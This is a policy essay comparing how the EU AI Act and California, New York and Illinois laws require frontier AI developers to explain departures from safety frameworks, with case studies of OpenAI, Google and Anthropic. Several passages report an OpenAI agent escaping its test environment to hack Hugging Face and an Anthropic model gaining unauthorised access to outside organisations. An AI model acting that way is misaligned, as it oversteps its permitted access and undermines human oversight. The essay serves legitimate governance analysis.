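Customers have more power over a developer than most shareholders do, but they would use it mainly to protect themselves. A hospital has good reason to ask why a developer skipped a test for medical errors, but much less reason to ask about a skipped test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, since the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. Some customers might prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it would refuse fewer of their requests.

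An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing harm because it pays the claims. Before renewing a policy, it could require the developer to explain any departures, and charge more if the reasons were poor. But policies have limits, so if a disaster caused $50 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. It would also struggle to price the risk of disasters that have never happened.

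Employees are often the first to know that a developer has departed from its own framework, and they can tell whether the published reason is the real one. But they depend on the developer for their pay and can lose their jobs over how they share what they know.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

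The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts don't settle who is right. A developer has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, including details that could help somebody misuse a model. But if OpenAI is right, employees who break its information policies can lose their jobs, so an outside evaluator cannot count on employees to supply whatever it needs. If the researchers are right, even employees whose work includes talking to an evaluator are at risk. Either way, an employee who knows that a published explanation is false needs to know in advance what they may tell an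 evaluator or regulator without the developer's permission.

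## Duties to explain in frontier AI law

Four laws require, or will soon require, frontier AI developers to explain some of their safety decisions: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. None is comply-or-explain regulation in the British sense. The EU lets a developer choose its methods as long as it meets the law's safety duties. The three states let a developer write its own safety framework and can fine it for breaking that framework, however good its reasons.

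### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were a voluntary forerunner of these laws. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, and to explain how they had chosen their risk thresholds. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess their models and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could answer that it involved no outsiders, without having to say why.

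These explanations were for the public, though companies could withhold sensitive details and share them with governments instead. The pledge had no penalty and did not require companies to explain a broken promise, so the six signatories without a framework did not have to say why they lacked one.

California's legislature later cited uneven reporting as grounds for a law. In findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

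### The EU's alternative adequate means

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose AI model providers mainly in two articles. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires their providers to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A model usually falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, although the Commission can include models below that threshold and exclude models above it.

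A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the EU Code of Practice. If it does not follow the Code, and no official European standard covers the matter, Article 55 requires it to show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", as quoted in METR's comparison of frontier AI laws.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that does not adhere to the Code of Practice has to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The Commission also expects the provider to explain how the measures ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures.

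A gap analysis could look much like a British company's statement on the Corporate Governance Code. If a provider gave its evaluation team ten business days to test a model, when the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 as appropriate for most risks, it would identify the difference and explain why ten days were enough. Unlike a British company, it could not simply argue that the shorter period suited it better, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to assess the risk properly whether or not it follows the Code of Practice.

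The explanation also goes to a regulator instead of the public. The guidelines do not require the provider to publish it, and they include a promise to keep confidential business information secret. The AI Office is better placed than shareholders to judge the explanation, because it can demand records. But independent researchers can't check an unpublished explanation, and other developers can't learn from it.

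The guidelines warn that providers that stay outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Providers that implement the Code's commitments may also receive smaller fines. Some providers may therefore sign for convenience, much as British companies comply with provisions to avoid an argument with their investors.

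The Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards will give providers a legal presumption that they comply. These are official European technical standards meant to replace the Code eventually.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta is the most prominent American developer not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent, as are NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic, all of which have safety frameworks. A company that is not on the list has to show compliance by other means only if it provides a model that the AI Act covers.

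xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must therefore use alternative means to show that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, so a provider can be inside the Code for one subject and outside it for another.

### What signatories of the EU Code must explain

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* owe explanations even when they follow it completely. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. In the report, the signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The European Commission's 2014 recommendation on corporate governance asked listed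 companies for a similar account of their decisions.

The signatory must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if it thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, but the signatory must still send an interim report with the main justification without delay. This timetable is much faster than the annual cycle of British corporate reporting. The signatory does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, so the requirement is not a licence.

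The chapter's security rules come closest to comply-or-explain. They set 25 security objectives and list measures for achieving each one. For example, a signatory should keep a secure internal registry of every device that stores an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that it can account for every copy. A signatory may depart from a listed measure, but it must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the alternative in its Model Report.

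That is a proof of equivalence, a stricter test than the UK Code's. The signatory can't argue that accounting for every copy matters less for a company like itself. The test works best when the objective is this clear. It would be harder to apply to an objective such as reducing the risk of sabotage, because it is hard to measure how much risk an alternative removes.

The chapter treats outside evaluation differently, by limiting the acceptable reasons for going without it. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless one of two conditions holds:

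- the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the chapter's criteria for a safe reference model
- the signatory searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator

The signatory must justify its reliance on either condition in the Model Report. If it found no evaluator, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Cost and competitive pressure are not acceptable reasons. The FCA's outgoing climate rule limited the acceptable reasons in a similar way.

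A recital (an introductory statement of purpose) encourages innovation in methods generally, stating that alternatives deserve recognition if providers can show that they are at least as safe and more efficient. The recital does not itself allow a signatory to skip a measure, but many measures require only what is "appropriate", which can include methods that go beyond the state of the art. A signatory that relies on such a method must keep its justification and give it to the AI Office on request.

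### Changes to frameworks and departures from them in the EU

The chapter also requires each signatory to have its own safety framework, follow it and keep it state-of-the-art. When a signatory updates its framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The requirement to stay state-of-the-art matters more than the explanation, because a developer that removed a useful safeguard could not rely on a well-written reason if the remaining framework had fallen behind the state of the art.

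A signatory must cover departures from its framework in a separate assessment, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". It must carry out this assessment at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and earlier if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it is no longer following the framework. If the signatory might depart from the framework again, it must also plan how to put this right.

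This is the closest any of these laws comes to a register of explained departures. But the chapter does not require signatories to publish the assessment or send it to the AI Office automatically, as they must with the framework, so the AI Office would have to ask for it. A developer could therefore record an honest reason for a departure and have nobody outside the company read it for years.

The public may see little of the rest either. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

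### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

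*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the European Commission's first choice and formal powers as an option where those discussions are not enough. A provider with a weak explanation can therefore expect more questions before it faces a fine. The FRC had wanted regulators to wait for a complaint from shareholders, but the AI Office does not have to, and it can reject a provider's reasons as well as ask for more detail.

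According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive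 vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

The AI Office could follow up using powers backed by fines if the law covers the incidents, but lawyers dispute that it does (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One possible difficulty is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer might therefore owe a full explanation for a released model but none for a more dangerous one that it is still testing.

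The AI Office's capacity is another limit. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If many providers offered their own alternatives to the Code, each alternative would need separate technical judgment, and a unit of that size could examine only a few in depth. The enforcement reported by early December consisted of requests for information, with no fines.

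### California's duty to follow a framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Unlike the British listing rules, the law also covers unlisted companies.

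Each large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. It sets almost no minimum for what the developer must do about them, so the developer writes most of the standard that the state will hold it to.

A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, even if it discloses the departure and gives a good reason. Reasons can still matter informally, because the attorney general decides whether to sue and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. But on a literal reading, a developer that replaces a promised test with a better one has broken the law unless its framework allowed the substitution.

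SB 53 makes developers' commitments enforceable, which gives developers a reason to write loose frameworks. A promise to run "appropriate" tests creates very little risk of liability compared with a promise to run a named test for 20 days before every release. Many commitments were already vague before SB 53.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is less than 0.2% of that revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover. A single penalty would not deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million by skipping a test, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The total could be larger if a court counted several violations, but the law does not define what counts as a single violation.

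### Does "describe how" mean "explain why not"?

The first of the ten subjects is standards, and the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If this obliged developers to explain which standards they had rejected, California would have something close to comply-or-explain, with outside standards serving as the code.

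The law can arguably be read that way. A developer that ignored every well-known standard could hardly describe its approach to incorporating standards without admitting this. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that listed the standards it followed but hid an important exception could violate that ban.

The wording points more strongly the other way. SB 53 names no standards, so a developer has no list of provisions to report against. It also requires a "justification" for changes to a framework and for redactions but uses "describe" for standards, which suggests that the legislature wanted less there. A developer could probably satisfy the text with a boilerplate sentence saying that it reviews recognised standards every year and adopts those that suit its models.

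California's rules on outside evaluators have the same weakness. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none did, the developer only has to say so, whereas an EU signatory would have to show that it met one of the two permitted conditions. California's disclosure does have the advantage of being public.

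The transparency report must also summarise the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. It need not list steps the developer did not take. A reader could compare the report with the framework to look for gaps, but would struggle to tell a skipped test from one that was run but not mentioned in the summary.

### Explaining changes and redactions in California

SB 53 lets developers change their own frameworks but requires them to explain material changes. A developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", which the law does not define.

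The explanation may come too late to influence anything. Suppose a developer removes a promised test from its framework on 1 March and releases a model without running the test on 5 March. It could publish the change and its reasons as late as 31 March, by which time people would have been using the model for almost four weeks. The attorney general might argue that the old framework still applied on 5 March because it was the only published one, but the law does not settle the point.

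The law also sets no standard for the justification. A developer could write that it changed the framework to reflect its latest understanding of the risks. This gives developers an incentive to amend a framework rather than break it. A developer that skips a test its framework requires risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that first deletes the test from the framework only has to publish a brief justification. The EU limits such amendments by requiring developers to keep their frameworks state-of-the-art, but California has no equivalent requirement.

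SB 53's rule on redactions is better designed. A developer may remove material from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The UK Code has no such procedure. But SB 53 does not routinely require developers to send the full text to an official, so a false reason for a redaction could easily go unnoticed.

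A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed its framework faces the same penalty as one that breaks the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. As in German company law, accuracy matters more than the quality of the reasons. A developer that gives a true but weak justification for a change is at much less legal risk than one that claims to have run a test it skipped.

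Employees can help the attorney general find false claims. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the authority to act. This partly addresses the concern raised by the dismissals at OpenAI, because an employee who reasonably believes that a published justification is false has at least one safe way to report it. The protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee could still be fired for sharing the same information with them.

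### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR describes the law as closely resembling SB 53 but requiring a more detailed framework. The extra detail could make departures from the framework easier to identify, since outsiders can check a specific promise more easily than a general approach. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although an incident report is separate from an explanation of a departure.

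In 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a compulsory independent audit as the law's most notable addition. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

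Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that one chamber had passed), the auditor must describe any material deviation and explain "its rationale". The auditor's report must also recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Illinois is therefore the only one of the four jurisdictions where the public should regularly see reasons for deviations from a framework written by someone other than the developer.

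The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also receive unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, so at least one outsider can check whether a redaction hides a departure. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which has an incentive to keep a client that will need another audit next year.

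METR calls the audit procedural because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. The auditor must report the rationale for a departure, but the bill does not clearly require an opinion on whether that rationale is sound. EU auditors have a similarly limited task when they check corporate governance statements.

A developer can be penalized for departing from its framework even if it explains why. The engrossed bill counts breaking one's own framework as a violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since the audit report goes to the attorney general, a developer that gives the auditor a candid reason may be supplying evidence against itself. That could encourage developers to argue that a departure was immaterial or that their framework allowed it.

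Illinois also goes further in protecting employees. It amended its general whistleblower law to ban retaliation against employees who in good faith disclose any violation of the new act. METR points out that this provision does not specify who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect disclosures to the press and the public. On that reading, it could also protect disclosures to an outside evaluator.

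### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws, and California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In July 2026, METR still listed the California law as in force and the other two as due to take effect. SB 53 also allows developers to meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. The engrossed Illinois bill includes a broader version of this option, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent independent audits.

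In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty would exceed California's limit for a single violation on the fifth day. If Congress passed a federal law that pre-empted the states' rules on frameworks without replacing them, developers could have fewer duties to explain.

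### How close each regime comes to comply-or-explain

The table compares how far each regime lets a developer depart from a published standard by explaining why.

| Regime | Standard | Who explains, and to whom | When | Sanction | True comply-or-explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The pledge and each company's own framework | Signatories, to the public | First frameworks due by February 2025 | None | No: voluntary, with no duty to explain a broken promise |
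| EU, outside the Code | AI Act, with the Code as a benchmark | Provider, to the AI Office | No annual date; the AI Office can ask at any time | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Partly: the provider may depart from the Code but not from the law, and its reasons need not be public |
| EU, inside the Code | The Code and the signatory's own framework | Signatory, mostly to the AI Office | By a model's release; within five business days of confirming a framework update | Same as outside the Code | Partly: some security measures allow an equivalent alternative, and outside evaluation has two permitted exceptions |
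| California | Developer's own framework | Large developer, to the public | At a model's release; within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | No for departures; changes to the framework need only a justification |
| New York | Developer's own, more detailed framework | Large developer, to the public | From 2027 | Similar to California | No, as in California |
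| Illinois | Developer's own framework | Large developer and its auditor, to the public | Yearly audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, in the engrossed bill | No: the auditor reports the reasons for a departure, but they do not excuse it |

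## How AI developers have explained departures from their safety frameworks

An AI developer can fail to follow a safety commitment by departing from a code that somebody else wrote, by breaking its own framework, or by rewriting the framework to permit its conduct. Suppose its framework promises 20 days of testing before each release, and it wants to release a model after ten. Doing so would break the framework, but the developer could avoid the breach by first reducing the requirement to ten days, even though the model would get no more testing.

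A company that reports against the UK Corporate Governance Code cannot rewrite the code itself. It can lobby the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) to change a provision it dislikes, but it must explain its departure until the change comes. Even where EU law lets a company choose its code, it chooses among codes that other bodies wrote.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework. When OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old version had a "deeply confused approach to misuse mitigations" and that the new one had fixed it. Judging whether a revision corrects a framework or weakens it is difficult, and depends on the reasons the developer gives.

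### Missing safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as breaking two of Google's promises. In July 2023 Google had promised the US government that it would publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. It had also signed the Seoul pledge at an international summit in 2024, whose signatories also agreed to be open about how they carried it out. Neither pledge set a deadline for individual reports.

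Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". In the introductory note to the 9 May version, Google still promised the technical report but no longer mentioned the regular reports.

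A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged. The lack of deadlines gives this defence some force, and Google was still calling the model a preview. But people were already using the model, and that label did not make it safer. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the model card "meager". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of violating the Seoul pledge. Google had given a timetable but no real reason for the delay, a mistake the FRC has also found in British companies' reports.

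OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plan to publish a system card. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", implying that OpenAI had nothing to explain.

The day after the launch, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. One example it gives is "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether a model is covered when this is unclear. OpenAI also promised to publish test results for "major deployments", which leaves it to judge which are major.

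OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4.1, since it already had more capable reasoning models. But its launch post reported that paid graders preferred the new model's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. A short comparison with models OpenAI had already tested would have shown why this improvement did not matter for safety. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported some safety results. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, and o3 and GPT-4o-mini did better. Such a test measures how well a model refuses harmful requests, not how dangerous its abilities would be if it complied.

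xAI's conduct was a clearer breach of a company's own framework. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which records no explanation from the company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

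OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and promised to clarify the condition in future versions of the framework.

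The framework gives this reading some support. Its cybersecurity table describes the misalignment risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Another table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. That requirement would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High rating alone were enough. But the column listing the required safeguards, where most readers would look for the rule, does not mention long-range autonomy as a condition.

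The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

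OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, it went without the safeguards because it had no evidence of the ability, though it admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on proxies. OpenAI also wrote in the same card that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen it make progress over tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove that the model could carry out a severe attack on its own, but OpenAI would have needed the safeguards if it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity.

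Even so, this is one of the better explanations a developer has given. OpenAI published it with the model's safety results, named the risks, and described how it monitored internal use. It also conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* nevertheless lists the case under "Evading the rules".

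After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The following month OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of its models with tools. This shows that the risk OpenAI had described in February was a practical one, though it doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

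Developers have also begun to write separate documents for their legal duties, which makes it harder to tell which commitments the law enforces. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. If a duty to explain covered only the legal document, a developer could depart from a stronger voluntary commitment without giving a reason.

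### Astra and the instruction to halt

If a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened security and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

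OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, but some training and evaluation met the new requirements and could continue.

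Whether this was a departure depends on whether a model that might be Critical counts as having reached the threshold, and whether the new controls meet the Critical standard that the framework requires before development can resume. OpenAI did not answer these questions. Neither post mentions the instruction to halt, so readers cannot tell which argument OpenAI would rely on. On 18 August the company was still only planning to revise the framework.

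In other respects OpenAI disclosed far more than a British company would have to, and much sooner. It told the public within a day that Astra might have crossed a threshold. It also estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### Anthropic's revisions

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models. The standard had covered every potential thief except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

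On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and referred readers to a changelog in the policy for details. The notice describes the change but doesn't give a reason for it or the number of employees who count as sophisticated insiders. Without that number, outsiders can't judge from the notice whether the revision was minor.

In Anthropic's defence, the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it said in its announcement that it was adopting them as a precaution. The old wording might therefore not have prevented the release. But because of the timing, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a standard aimed at the wrong threat or lowered one it was about to miss.

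Another dispute that month concerned Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this commitment and that its main version history did not flag the removal, though a marked-up copy of the policy discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By March 2025 it had also defined capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3. The change itself may have mattered less than how Anthropic recorded it, since readers had to compare documents to find out what had happened to the commitment.

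The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 introduced published safety goals and Risk Reports covering all deployed models, with provisions for external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

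Anthropic (2026) published its reasoning the same day, saying the rewrite was based on what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. He added that the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation, competitive pressure, was oversimplified but didn't seem wrong.

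The old policy was also becoming harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

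Anthropic explained why it withdrew its promise to pause, but even a good explanation doesn't fully make up for the loss to people who had relied on that promise. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company has that freedom. Version 3.2 was a more substantial improvement because it let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

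Anthropic's most candid explanation is older. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced a specified autonomy test without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

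Anthropic gave some account of each departure from its framework and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This account, including the convenient remedy, is close to what a British company would write under a comply-or-explain code.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains something closer to a comply-or-explain rule. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and can then make the adjustment only if it:

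- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats the promise to acknowledge any adjustment. But OpenAI does not promise to do so before releasing a model, or to publish its evidence about the rival or its assessment of the overall risk. The public would therefore learn that OpenAI had relaxed a safeguard and get some evidence that it was still ahead of the rival, but might not learn whether the change was safe.

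Supporters of such clauses can argue that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded to the new framework.

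A developer could meet the requirement to stay more protective than its rival and still drop most of its safeguards. Suppose, with invented scores, that two careful developers each have safeguards that score 80, and a careless one releases a model with safeguards that score 30. The first careful developer could drop to 31, and the second could then point to the first and drop to 32. Each would still be more protective than the company it was responding to. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and each developer assesses that for itself.

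Other developers have also made their standards relative, with fewer conditions. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed weaker safeguards if the company's own contribution to the risk would be small.

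If a developer's framework has a clause that lets it relax a safeguard, using that clause does not break the framework, so SB 53 would not penalise the developer for it. OpenAI's framework has such a clause, but OpenAI did not invoke it in its published explanations for GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra.

### How the explanations compare

The table shows grades for six of these explanations on the FRC's five criteria. The FRC has not assessed any of them, and the grades in the last column are especially a matter of judgment.

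| Case | Reason given, and when | Context | Rationale | Risks and mitigation | Whether and when it will comply | Understandable and persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full report to follow general availability; about three weeks after launch | Partly met | Missed | Missed | Partly met | Missed |
| GPT-4.1 | Not a frontier model; within a day of launch | Partly met | Partly met | Missed | Partly met | Missed |
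| Anthropic's ASL-3 change (website notice) | None beyond "minor revision"; eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Met | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Ambiguous wording and no evidence of autonomy; in the system card | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Lessons from earlier versions; same day | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
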